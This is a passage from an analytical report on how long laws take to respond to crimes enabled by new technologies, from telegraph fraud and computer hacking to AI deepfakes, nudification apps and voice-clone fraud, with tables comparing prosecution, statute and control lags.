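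Parliament did so in the Computer Misuse Act, which became law on 29 June 1990. It made unauthorised access an offence in itself, with heavier penalties for anyone who intended a further crime or altered data. The Act came two years and two months after the Lords' ruling and more than five years after the break-in. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to English law, spent some of that time studying the issue. The bill then came from an ordinary member of Parliament, Michael Colvin, rather than from the government.

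### ILOVEYOU and the Budapest Convention

On 4 May 2000, people around the world received an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", often from someone they knew. The attachment was a program, but it looked like a text file because Windows usually hid the file extension. When opened, it sent the same email to everyone in the user's address book, overwrote files and tried to download software to steal passwords. Within days it had reached millions of computers, and estimates of the damage ran to billions of dollars.

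Investigators traced the worm to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student. The Philippines had no law against writing or releasing such a program. Prosecutors turned to a 1998 law on "access devices", meant mainly for credit card fraud, and to older offences such as malicious mischief. On 21 August the Department of Justice dropped the charges because the access device law didn't apply and there was too little evidence for the other offences. The journalist Geoff White reported in 2020 that de Guzman had admitted writing the worm to steal passwords because he couldn't afford internet access.

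The Philippines had by then passed a law against hacking and viruses. President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act on 14 June 2000, 41 days after the outbreak. It set a prison term of six months to three years, but it couldn't apply to de Guzman because the Philippine constitution forbids punishing an act that was legal at the time. The 41 days overstate how fast the legislature worked, because the Act was mostly about electronic documents and signatures and the Philippine Congress had been working on it since before the outbreak.

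American prosecutors couldn't bring him to trial either, although the worm had damaged computers all over the United States. Extradition generally requires that the act be a crime in both countries, so the gap in Philippine law protected de Guzman from prosecution abroad as well, as long as he stayed at home.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, was already drafting a treaty to close such gaps. Its Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Work had begun in 1997, so the worm didn't cause the treaty, though it gave the drafters a good example. Countries that join must outlaw acts including unauthorised access, damage to data, and forgery or fraud committed by computer. They must also be able to order internet companies to preserve evidence that might otherwise be erased, and must keep a contact point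 open day and night for urgent requests from abroad.

The Budapest Convention came into force on 1 July 2004, and about eighty countries have joined. The Philippines joined in 2018, eighteen years after ILOVEYOU.

Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, complain that cybercrime laws often use technology-specific language that soon becomes outdated. The drafters of the Convention tried to avoid this by referring to "computer systems" and "data" in general, so the offences apply to phones and rented servers as well as the desktop computers of 2001.

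A more serious weakness is that a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Russia and China have not joined, and a criminal in either country can be as hard to bring before an American court as de Guzman was.

### Spam, the slow case

On 3 May 1978, Gary Thuerk, a salesman for a computer company, sent an advertisement to about 400 users of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. People usually call this the first spam, or unsolicited bulk email. The US Congress passed its first law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, 25 years later, in December 2003.

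But Thuerk was advertising real computers under his real name, which was a nuisance but doesn't count as misuse. Spam became misuse when senders began to forge their addresses, promote frauds or send their messages through other people's computers. In 1997, for example, a student in San Diego sent out bulk advertisements with a false return address at flowers.com. The domain's owner, a woman in Texas, received thousands of returned messages. That November, a Texas court ordered the student to pay damages under the old civil law of nuisance and trespass. Existing law thus led to a sanction within the year, while the federal statute came about six years after the case.

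States passed spam laws before Congress did. Nevada passed one in 1997, and Washington State banned false return addresses the following year. By 2003 more than thirty states had spam laws, and businesses that advertised by email wanted a single national law to replace them. California had passed a law requiring a recipient's consent before anyone could send an advertisement, but the federal CAN-SPAM Act overrode it before it took effect.

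The federal Act allows unsolicited advertising as long as the sender gives a postal address, doesn't deceive people about the message's sender or subject, and stops when asked. It also criminalized sending bulk email with forged headers or through a hijacked computer. Like the do-not-call list for telephone sales, it mostly affected businesses that were willing to obey.

In November 2008 two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian firm whose servers controlled networks of hijacked computers, and the world's spam dropped by more than half overnight. This was the clearest sudden fall in spam, and it had little to do with the Act. Spam recovered within months as the spammers found other servers, so even this fall doesn't mark the end of the control lag.

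### Does a failed prosecution speed up legislation?

A failed prosecution ought to prompt a new law, because it shows legislators what the old one missed. The table compares five failed prosecutions with three crimes that led to new laws mainly because of the publicity they received. One of the failed prosecutions was United States v. Brown, in which a federal appeal court held in 1991 that a computer program wasn't "goods" that a person could steal and carry between states. A bill printed in the Congressional Record (1995) cited that decision as the reason for a new offence of stealing information by computer, and Congress widened the 1986 Act in October 1996.

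| Event | Next targeted law | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Lund's conviction overturned, 1977 | Virginia, 1978 | About 1 year |
| Case against Weg fails, 1982 | New York, 1986 | About 4 years |
| McGraw's conviction overturned, 1985 | Indiana, 1986 | About 1 year |
| Gold and Schifreen win in the Lords, 1988 | Computer Misuse Act, 1990 | 2 years 2 months |
| Case against Brown fails, 1991 | Federal amendment, 1996 | Over 5 years |
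| Dog-track fraud reported, 1977 | Florida, 1978 | About 1 year |
| 414s' break-ins reported, 1983 | First federal law, 1984 | 14 months |
| ILOVEYOU outbreak, May 2000 | Philippines, June 2000 | 41 days |

The median delay before a law passed was just over two years after a failed prosecution and about one year after a publicised crime. The difference is larger if both delays are counted from the crime, because an appeal court rules long after it. Virginia's legislature responded promptly to the Lund decision, but Lund had used the computer years earlier.

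These examples are too few to prove much, and I have left out publicised crimes that led to no new law. In 1978 Stanley Rifkin stole $10.2 million from a Los Angeles bank by learning the code for wire transfers and telephoning in an order. The theft made front pages, and supporters of a federal computer crime law cited such cases, but Congress took six years to pass a law.

Nugent provides better evidence by looking at the laws as a group. By 1991, 49 states had some form of computer crime law, and Nugent found that only Virginia's was a response to a failed prosecution. The timing of Indiana's law is weak evidence that it was another, because by 1986 nearly every state was passing one. Nugent could suggest only "widespread publicity about potential problems" as the cause of the other states' laws.

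Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce (1988), in *Process of Criminalization*, reached a similar conclusion. They found no organised opposition to the laws and little lobbying for them. Journalists were crucial because they supplied the figures on computer crime and much of the public's idea of what to do about it. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce regard the laws as largely symbolic, a way to teach a new generation that other people's data was private property. That would explain why Florida passed a law unanimously and then went years without using it.

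The Philippine law is even harder to reconcile with the idea that failed prosecutions drive legislation, because it was signed 68 days before the case against de Guzman collapsed. Officials knew from the start that they might have nothing to charge him with, and that embarrassment was enough to prompt the law.

A failed prosecution seems to affect what goes into a law. Virginia first responded to Lund by adding computer time and services to its larceny law, which the court had found did not cover them. Britain made unauthorised access a crime, the act for which Gold and Schifreen had gone free. After the publicity over the 414s, by contrast, Congress at first passed a law that did not cover hospital computers.

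### Were the quick laws worse?

The American law of 1984 is an example of a rushed statute. One clause made it a crime to use or disclose information from a government computer without authorisation. Read literally, it covered documents that the government had to give to anyone who asked. On the next-to-last day of the session, the Senate voted unanimously to narrow the clause, but the House never considered the change. Congress then attached the original wording to a spending bill, along with hundreds of pages of other crime legislation. In remarks printed with the Senate Judiciary Committee's report, Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy called this a graphic lesson in the shortcomings of such legislation.

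Congress corrected the mistake two years later. The 1986 Act limited the clause to outsiders and to employees who broke into another department's computers. An official who looked at the wrong file in their own department might face discipline, but not prosecution under that clause.

The phrase that caused the most trouble, "exceeds authorized access", came from the 1986 law, which Congress passed after nearly two years of study. The phrase replaced a 1984 provision covering people who were allowed to use a computer but did so "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". The committee described the change as a simplification. Mathias and Leahy thought it removed one of the law's murkier grounds for prosecution, at least for government employees.

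In 2008 federal prosecutors tried Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false profile on the social network MySpace to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. No federal offence obviously fitted, so they argued that breaking MySpace's terms of service was unauthorised access to a computer. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but in 2009 the judge threw out the verdict because upholding it would have made criminals of everyone who ignored a website's rules.

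The Supreme Court settled much of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted about $5,000 to look up a number plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled six to three that people exceed their access only when they enter files or databases closed to them, whatever their motive. It said the government's reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It also noted that Congress had removed the law's reference to purposes in 1986.

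The hasty clause lasted only two years, but the considered one caused disputes for 35. Legislative Intent Service's *Title 18, United States Code section 1030* (2010) lists ten amendments to the Act between 1986 and 2008, which does not fit well with Dickinson's complaint that technology-specific laws stay fixed while technology changes. In 1986 the committee had deliberately confined the law to cases with a strong federal interest, such as those involving government and bank computers. The 1996 amendment extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which soon meant almost every computer on the internet. As a result, a phrase that had mattered mainly to civil servants and bank staff now applied to anyone who used the web.

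Britain's slower law had the opposite fault. In 2004 a teenager, David Lennon, sent about five million emails to a former employer to overwhelm its server. A judge ruled in 2005 that he had no case to answer, because a mail server exists to receive email and so its owner had authorised every message. The High Court reversed that ruling in 2006, and Parliament amended the Act the same year to make sure it covered such attacks.

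The Philippines took 41 days to pass its Electronic Commerce Act. Twelve years later, its Congress passed a much longer Cybercrime Prevention Act. The country's supreme court suspended the new law within a month, and in 2014 struck down several parts, including a ban on unsolicited commercial email. The earlier law had not been suspended or struck down.

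## The lags compared, and what shortened them

The histories of the five technologies contain sixteen misuses with at least one known lag. The table gives lags in years unless another unit is shown. Bold type marks the main case for each technology, chosen under the rule of preferring the earliest documented misuse. "Unfinished" means the misuse had not declined permanently by the last date with evidence.

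| Misuse and place | First recorded | Prosecution lag | Statute lag | Control lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False telegraph signals, France** | 1834 | Unknown | 3 | Unknown |
| False and forged telegrams, Britain | 1847 | About 19 | 37 | Unknown |
| Interception of telegrams, California | 1864 | Under 1 | −2 | Unknown |
| Leaks by telegraph clerks, Britain | 1883 | Unknown | −20 | Unknown |
| Forged telegraph money orders, Britain | 1891 | 5 weeks | −7 | Just under 4, later reversed |
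| **Car theft, United States** | 1904 | Unknown | 15 | 87 |
| **Telephone swindles, Britain** | 1883 | Unknown | 135 | Unknown |
| Boiler rooms, United States | 1920–40 | Unknown | 12 to 32 | Unfinished, at least 85 |
| Blue boxes, United States | 1961 | 7 or less | −9 | Unknown |
| **Photocopied dollar bills, United States** | 1967 | Under 18 months | 25 | Unfinished, at least 33 |
| Banknotes from colour copiers, United States | By 1989 | Under 2 | 3 or more | Unfinished, at least 11 |
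| **Computer fraud, Minnesota** | 1966 | Unknown | 16 | Unknown |
| Break-in to Prestel, Britain | 1984 | Unknown | Over 5 | Unknown |
| Internet worm, United States | 1988 | Under 15 months | −2 | Unknown |
| Spam with forged addresses, United States | 1997 | Under 1 | 6 | Unfinished, at least 11 |
| ILOVEYOU worm, Philippines | 2000 | Unknown | 41 days | Unknown |

Two of the statute lags in bold, France's 3 years and Britain's 135, are doubtful because they depend on a broad definition of targeted law.

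Los Angeles recorded its first car theft on 16 November 1904, and the Dyer Act became law on 29 October 1919, just under 15 years later. The national theft rate peaked in 1991, 87 years after that first theft. For money orders, Samuel Bryant forged his form on 9 November 1891 and pleaded guilty in the court session of 14 December, 35 days later. Parliament had made forging a telegram a crime in 1884, seven years before the fraud, so that lag is minus seven years. The Post Office made its confirming telegram compulsory in August 1895, three years and nine months after the fraud.

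### The claim under each measure

The prosecution lag is known for eight of the sixteen misuses. It ranges from five weeks to about nineteen years, with a median under eighteen months. This median makes courts look quicker than they were, because the first record of a crime is often the report of a trial. Among the five main cases, the lag is known only for the photocopied dollar bills.

Statutes took much longer. In the main cases, the lag ranges from 3 to 135 years, with a median of 16. Across all sixteen misuses, it ranges from minus 20 to 135 years, and the median drops to about five.

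Control lags are the longest and the least certain. Only two of the six ended, one after about four years and the other after 87, and the four-year lag reopened when the Post Office dropped its check. Even if the four unfinished lags had ended on the last date for which there is evidence, the median of the six would be 22 years.

Five negative statute lags seem more than enough to refute the strong form of the claim, that misuse always comes first. But the British leaks and the Californian interceptions may well have begun, unrecorded, before the laws against them. The money orders are much safer evidence, because nobody could have forged one before the service opened, five years after Parliament passed the law.

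A defender of the strong form could fairly reply that a forged money order was just another forged telegram, and fraudsters had been using those since the 1840s. If "misuse" means any crime committed with the telegraph, the money orders are no longer a counterexample, and by similar reasoning neither are the blue boxes or the internet worm. The strong form then holds as a claim about targeted law, but it still fails as a claim about rules in general because of Britain's early speed limits.

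The weak form of the claim, that targeted law usually follows misuse, fits the record better, holding in all five main cases and in eleven of the sixteen rows. The popular version, in which the law arrives years later, also fits most of them. ILOVEYOU is the only misuse that was followed by a statute within a year.

### Changing the country or the first case

The next table shows the median statute lag recalculated with one choice changed at a time. The last row instead uses the lowest available figure for each technology.

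| Choice | Telegraph | Car | Telephone | Photocopier | Computer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cases | 3 | 15 | 135 | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| British telegrams replace French signals | 37 | 15 | 135 | 25 | 16 | 25 |
| American boiler rooms replace British swindles | 3 | 15 | 12 to 32 | 25 | 16 | 15 or 16 |
| Florida's dog-track fraud replaces Minnesota's bank fraud | 3 | 15 | 135 | 25 | 1 | 15 |
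| Lowest lag for every technology | −20 | 15 | −9 | 3 or more | −2 | −2 |

Every lag in the first four rows is positive, so the weak form still holds when the country changes. But the median changes quite a lot. Counting the optical and electric telegraphs as different machines is enough to raise it from 16 years to 25.

Three of the five lags in the last row are negative, which is enough to refute the weak form. That row's selection of cases breaks the rule for choosing a first case, because it leaves out earlier misuse, in some cases decades earlier. But a speaker who cites only the Morris worm and the blue box is selecting cases in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

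If the 2019 ban on pension calls doesn't count as targeted law, Britain's statute lag for the telephone still hasn't ended after more than 140 years. The median would stay the same, since the telephone already had the longest lag. But the telephone might then count against the weak form, because Parliament would have left it to existing law.

### Why five cases can't show a trend

If the gap between crime and law is widening, later crimes should have longer statute lags. In order of first misuse, the lags in the main cases are 3, 135, 15, 16 and 25 years. Their rank correlation with that order is 0.4, a mild rise, on a scale from 1 if the lags always rise to minus 1 if they always fall. Replacing France's 3 years with Britain's 37 changes it to minus 0.5, a mild fall. The direction of the trend therefore depends on whether the optical telegraph, which signalled with wooden arms, counts as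 the same technology as the electric telegraph.

Neither result means much, because shuffling any five different numbers at random produces a fall at least that steep more than one time in five. Recent cases also can't show very long lags yet. A crime first recorded in 1990 could have a completed lag of at most 36 years today, so recent lags will tend to look short even if nothing has changed.

### Failed prosecutions

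In the computer cases, the median delay between a failed prosecution and a new law was just over two years. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) covers a much larger set of American cases, in which Congress changed a statute after the Supreme Court had ruled on its meaning. The median delay in those cases was 4.64 years, but it was slightly under two and a half years when Congress mainly wanted to correct what it considered a bad interpretation.

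These figures measure how long Congress took to override a ruling, so they exclude rulings it never overrode. Most of the rulings they include had nothing to do with technology or crime.

The study is more useful on what makes Congress likely to respond. A federal agency was noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides, and Congress sided with the agency in three-quarters of those. Overrides were also more common when the judges had invited Congress to act, as the English Court of Appeal left hacking to Parliament in the Prestel case. A failed prosecution therefore probably leads to a statute sooner when a government department takes the complaint to the legislature. Christiansen and Eskridge stress that these are correlations, so the agencies may have backed changes that were coming anyway.

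The delay also depends on what else the legislature is doing. The median delay rose from 3.81 years in the 1970s to 7.84 in the 2000s, when Congress spent more of its time on terrorism, taxes and health care. Only 28 overrides date from the 2000s, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

### Public scandals

The best long-run evidence on scandals comes from business. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, searched newspapers and legal records in 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015 and found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict a new regulation, after controlling for the country's earlier regulations.

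Scandals made regulation slightly more likely. A country with a scandal in each of the previous three years was about 6% more likely to regulate than one with none. Earlier regulation had roughly twice that effect. The study found no such link between scandals and regulation before 1946, after 1970, or in countries with a French legal tradition. Hail and colleagues suggest that scandals and rules became so frequent after 1970 that the test could no longer separate them.

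Scandals about violence have also had mixed effects on legislation. From the late 1930s, many American states passed "sexual psychopath" laws, which let them commit sex offenders to locked mental hospitals. Tamara Rice Lave describes these laws as a response to a few high-profile crimes. But *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that mass shootings had no significant effect on the passage of laws tightening gun restrictions. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting.

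Organised disagreement may explain the difference. A review in Prospect describes a survey by Culpepper and Lee of 36,000 people in four countries about climate change. Americans were unusually certain that they understood the issue well enough to have an opinion. The review suggests that scandals lose their power to bring about change where opinion has hardened like this, and gives the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example. In 1978, hardly anyone had a fixed opinion on computer crime, and Florida's legislature passed its computer crime law unanimously.

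Scandals are also an unreliable guide to timing because other events can prompt regulation. According to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic have set off major American financial laws, and it is almost impossible to predict which events will do so. Responses also vary in strength, from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to much tighter standards, according to *Policy Shock*, a collection of essays on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises.

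The historical cases suggest that having a draft ready helped legislators act quickly, a simpler explanation that the usual list of causes leaves out. Legislators already had one in three of the quickest responses to a publicised crime, those of Florida, the US Congress after the 414s' break-ins, and the Philippines.

### Organised victims

The telegraph and the car provide the best evidence that an organised victim can get a law passed. The British Post Office and the American car insurers each got a new criminal offence created within about a year of raising the problem with lawyers or legislators.

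In both cases, though, most of the statute lag had passed before the victim asked for legislation. The insurers had been tracking stolen cars together for six years before they suggested creating a federal crime, and the Post Office wanted a new law only when somebody copied its stationery. An organised victim seems to shorten the time between a proposal and a statute when its own money or reputation is at risk.

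A law can also pass without such a victim. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce found that individual experts and legislators pushed for the computer crime laws, with little help from interest groups.

### Old statutes that prosecutors can extend

An old statute with suitable wording shortens the prosecution lag, as it did for the photocopied dollar bills and the forged money orders. But it can lengthen the statute lag, because legislators have little reason to write a new offence while prosecutors are winning with the old one. This helps to explain why the statute lag was 25 years for the photocopier and 135 for the British telephone. When the Philippines found that it had no law to use against ILOVEYOU's author, it passed one in 41 days. A statute lag can therefore be long because existing law was working, or short because it had failed badly. Britain's false telegrams are an exception, since the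 statute lag was long even though prosecutors seldom knew whom to charge.

Small amendments to existing statutes don't always come quickly either. Virginia amended its larceny law about a year after the Lund decision, but Congress took eighty years to adapt its mail fraud law to wire and radio.

### One legislature or many

The record offers little evidence that a country with a single national legislature acts sooner than a federation, even though fewer people have to agree. Britain's Parliament made hacking a crime in 1990, twelve years after Florida and long after nearly every other American state.

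Having many legislatures increases the chance that one will act early, and the others can then copy its law. But the early law does little to help victims elsewhere. Minnesota passed its computer crime law four years after Florida did, and car thieves took advantage of state borders until Congress intervened.

Bodies that can make rules without a legislature have acted faster. The American stock market regulator responded to the flash crash within weeks, and the Post Office changed its procedures about four months after Bryant's fraud. Both already had the power to act, but only over organisations they controlled or supervised, and neither could create a new crime.

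### When a quick law did little to the crime

The factors that speed up the passage of a law may do nothing to reduce the crime. Thirty American states passed computer crime laws between 1982 and 1985, but Michalowski and Pfuhl (1991), in *Technology, property, and law*, found no matching wave of prosecutions. They argue that legislators wanted to bring information, a new kind of valuable thing, under the established rules of property and to protect existing relationships between power and knowledge. Their finding suggests that prosecutors had not been waiting for these laws, but it doesn't prove that the laws failed, because a law can deter people without many prosecutions.

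Hail and colleagues found something similar in business. Corporate scandals were about 12% more likely in the years after new regulation. Firms may have moved their misconduct to areas that the rules didn't cover. Or explicit rules may have made existing misconduct easier to recognise, in which case the rise would partly be a sign of success.

Denno (1998), in *Life Before the Modern Sex Offender Statutes*, reports that states had few treatments to offer the offenders they committed under sexual psychopath laws, and that many states repealed these laws in the mid-1970s after constitutional challenges. States passed a new generation of such laws in the 1990s.

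### Few manufacturers able to change the product

The clearest falls in crime followed changes to a product or procedure, such as immobilisers in cars and the Post Office's confirming telegram. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* reports that 15 of 16 studies of immobilisers in Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States found that the devices reduced theft. Such changes are easier to make when few organisations have to agree.

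Manufacturers also need a reason to act, even when there are only a few of them. American car makers and Xerox both resisted changes while the losses fell on other people.

In 1992, with vehicle crime at a record level, the British Home Secretary called in car makers, pressed them to improve security voluntarily and threatened to name the models that thieves stole most. The government then published an index of theft risk by make and model. A 1995 European directive made immobilisers compulsory on new cars from October 1998. This law, unlike most of the others, probably helped to reduce the crime. It required manufacturers to change their cars, whereas the Dyer Act applied to thieves.

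Even a good design takes years to spread through products already in use. Ten years after Australia required immobilisers on new cars, 29% of its vehicles still lacked an approved one. To get immobilisers into older cars sooner, Western Australia paid owners $30 towards fitting one from 1997, and from 1999 it required one on used cars when they changed hands.

Thieves took 73.8 of every 10,000 cars fitted under the voluntary scheme, which were nearly fifteen years old on average, compared with 109.9 of every 10,000 cars of similar age without immobilisers. Owners who volunteered may have been more careful about locking up or parking, so the immobilisers may not account for the whole difference. A separate statistical model estimated that the compulsory scheme reduced the state's vehicle thefts by 8% a year. Most of that reduction was in joyriding. The scheme had much less effect on professional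 thieves, who could tow a car away or steal its key.

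## AI-enabled crime and the legal response so far

AI-enabled crime is crime in which an AI system does all or much of the work of deceiving people, producing illegal content or breaking into computer systems. The first well-documented cases date from late 2017, so no lag in the legal response can yet be longer than nine years. The table uses the same three measures as for the older technologies.

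| Crime and place | First recorded | Prosecution lag | Statute lag | Control lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, United States | Late 2017 | 5 years or less | About 15 months (Virginia) or 7 years 5 months (federal) | Unfinished |
| "Nudified" pictures of schoolgirls, Spain | September 2023 | Under 1 year | Just under 3 years (EU ban) | Unfinished |
| Fraud with a cloned voice, Britain | March 2019 | Unknown | At least 7 years | Unknown |
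| Robocalls in a cloned voice, United States | January 2024 | 7 months | 18 days | Unknown |
| Malware written with AI, Japan | March 2023 | 19 months | At least 3 years | Unknown |

### Sexual deepfakes in the United States

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which a machine-learning program had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The program ran on free software and learned from pictures anyone could find online. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on the videos that December. Reddit closed the forum devoted to them in February 2018, but by then other people had turned the method into an app.

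In March 2019, Virginia passed the first criminal law against faked intimate pictures. It already had a law against "revenge porn", the publication of someone's intimate pictures to harass them, and the legislature extended it to cover faked ones. Offenders faced up to a year in jail.

Fifteen months is quick, but the first victims waited longer. Many of the actresses lived in California, which gave victims a right to sue in October 2019. Congress didn't make publishing such pictures a federal crime until May 2025.

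Prosecutors in other states had to rely on older offences. Patrick Carey, a Long Island man, altered pictures of women he had known at school and posted them on a pornographic website. New York had no suitable deepfake law, so prosecutors charged him with crimes including stalking and promoting a sexual performance by a child. He pleaded guilty in December 2022 and went to jail for six months. The district attorney complained that the state's laws were inadequate. The prosecution lag is at most five years, because there may have been an earlier American conviction.

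### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a real person without consent, whether the images are genuine or made with AI. The criminal provisions took effect at once, according to the National Law Review, while online platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. A platform must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), and immediately sent warning letters to several platforms.

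James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes his case, which began before the Act existed. In January 2025 local police charged him with misdemeanours after a woman reported that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Some of his messages included AI-generated pictures of her having sex with relatives. After his release, he kept harassing his victims. Police charged him with more misdemeanours in April and, after further complaints, passed the case to the FBI in June.

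Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 AI models on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty*. He had posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, less than eleven months after the Act passed, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that September.

Most of that sentence probably doesn't come from the new law. The Act's maximum is two years for publishing a fake image of an adult and three for one of a child. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene pictures of child sexual abuse, both much older offences with heavier penalties. But the Act let prosecutors charge him for the fake pictures of adult women, which no Ohio law specifically banned.

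He was also easy to find, because he kept telephoning people who knew him. Experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such prosecutions are getting harder. Authorities have sometimes acted against the websites instead. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized several that published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported.

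The Constitution limits what an American statute can cover. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images privately at home if they show no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such images.

Nothing suggests that the crime has started to fall. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

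### Why Scotland's law fitted and England's didn't

Britain's legal response to deepfakes has depended on how two parliaments worded revenge porn laws before deepfakes existed. The English law was passed in 2015, two years before the Reddit videos. It excluded any picture that was sexual only because somebody had altered it, so it covered almost no deepfakes.

The Scottish Parliament's 2016 law covered a picture or film that "appears to show" a person in an intimate situation, even if someone had altered it. A face-swapped video fits that description. But the image must originally have come from a camera, so an entirely AI-generated picture might not count.

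In England, the Online Safety Act 2023 removed the exclusion and made it a crime to share a deepfake, nearly six years after the first ones appeared. Making a deepfake without sharing it remained legal. In June 2025 Parliament created an offence of making or requesting one, but the government didn't bring it into force until February 2026, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok.

This is good evidence for Jones's view that the same technology strains the law in some countries and not in others. It also shows the limits of Dickinson's advice to rely on general law, because England's older law was general enough, but one exception made it unusable for this purpose.

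### What prompted the EU ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. One called DeepNude went on sale in 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press report, but copies and imitations spread. In September 2023 families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that local boys had used an app to make fake nudes of more than twenty girls, some as young as 11. In mid-2024 a youth court sentenced fifteen children to a year's probation for offences that already existed in law, including creating child abuse images.

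The EU banned AI "nudifier" apps after a different case, not in response to the Spanish one. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, which is built into the social network X. Within days people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes the ban to the resulting outrage.

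The timing supports that explanation. The European Commission had proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on 19 November 2025, mostly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its rules. Members of the European Parliament added the ban in March 2026, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May. The EU signed it on 8 July, just over six months after the Grok scandal began, a pace that ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) calls a sprint.

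The official reasons are broader. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems and doesn't single out one product. But nudification apps had been widely used for years, so they can't explain why the EU acted in 2026. Grok probably explains the timing, and the older apps help explain why the ban covers more than Grok. Legislators were also already negotiating a suitable bill, as they had been in several of the quick responses to computer crime.

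The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It forbids a company to offer an AI system in two situations:

- The company intends the system to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- The company doesn't intend this, but people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the system do it, and the company has no reasonable safeguards to stop them.

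A general image generator such as Grok falls into the second category. Its maker can comply by filtering requests and results, training the system to refuse, and fixing reported weaknesses. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, had warned during the negotiations that a badly drafted ban could harm open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It wanted the ban to exempt developers with proper safeguards. The final text largely does so, judging safeguards by what is reasonable for the particular system, including how the developer released it. This protects honest developers, but if someone strips the safeguards out of a downloaded model, that person may be the only one who can be punished.

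Commission officials had called the Grok pictures "clearly illegal" before the ban existed. The ban adds to existing law by applying mainly to the company that supplies the tool, whereas national criminal law applies to the person who makes or shares a picture. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to criminalise the sharing of such deepfakes by June 2027. The AI Act's duties on users generally exclude people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a schoolboy who makes a picture at home is still subject to national law.

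Many of these companies are harder to reach than xAI. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible in the EU on 3 December, one day into the ban. That is far too soon to judge the ban, but these businesses are the least likely to comply voluntarily.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a caller he believed was his boss at the firm's German parent company. He recognised the slight accent and the melody of the voice, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The money moved on to Mexico. He became suspicious only when the caller asked for a second payment.

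The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, reported that criminals had used AI to imitate the boss's voice. Nobody has published a recording, so a talented human mimic could have done it instead. If the insurer was right, this is the earliest well-documented fraud of its kind.

British law already covered this fraud, since the Fraud Act 2006 applies to any dishonest false representation made for gain, whatever the means. But investigators identified no suspects, the same difficulty as with the false telegrams of the 1840s. Britain has still not passed a statute specifically against fraud with cloned voices, and one would probably have added nothing in this case.

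Later losses were much larger. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million. When Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, the police had announced no arrests.

The people whom prosecutors do convict tend to live in the prosecutors' own country. David Sanchez of Florida pretended to be the popular online streamer N3ON and persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it. He opened accounts in the streamer's name, signed agreements and sent a recording in an AI-generated copy of the streamer's voice. The organisers paid him about $260,000. In November 2026 a judge sentenced Sanchez to 47 months in prison, according to the US Department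 of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

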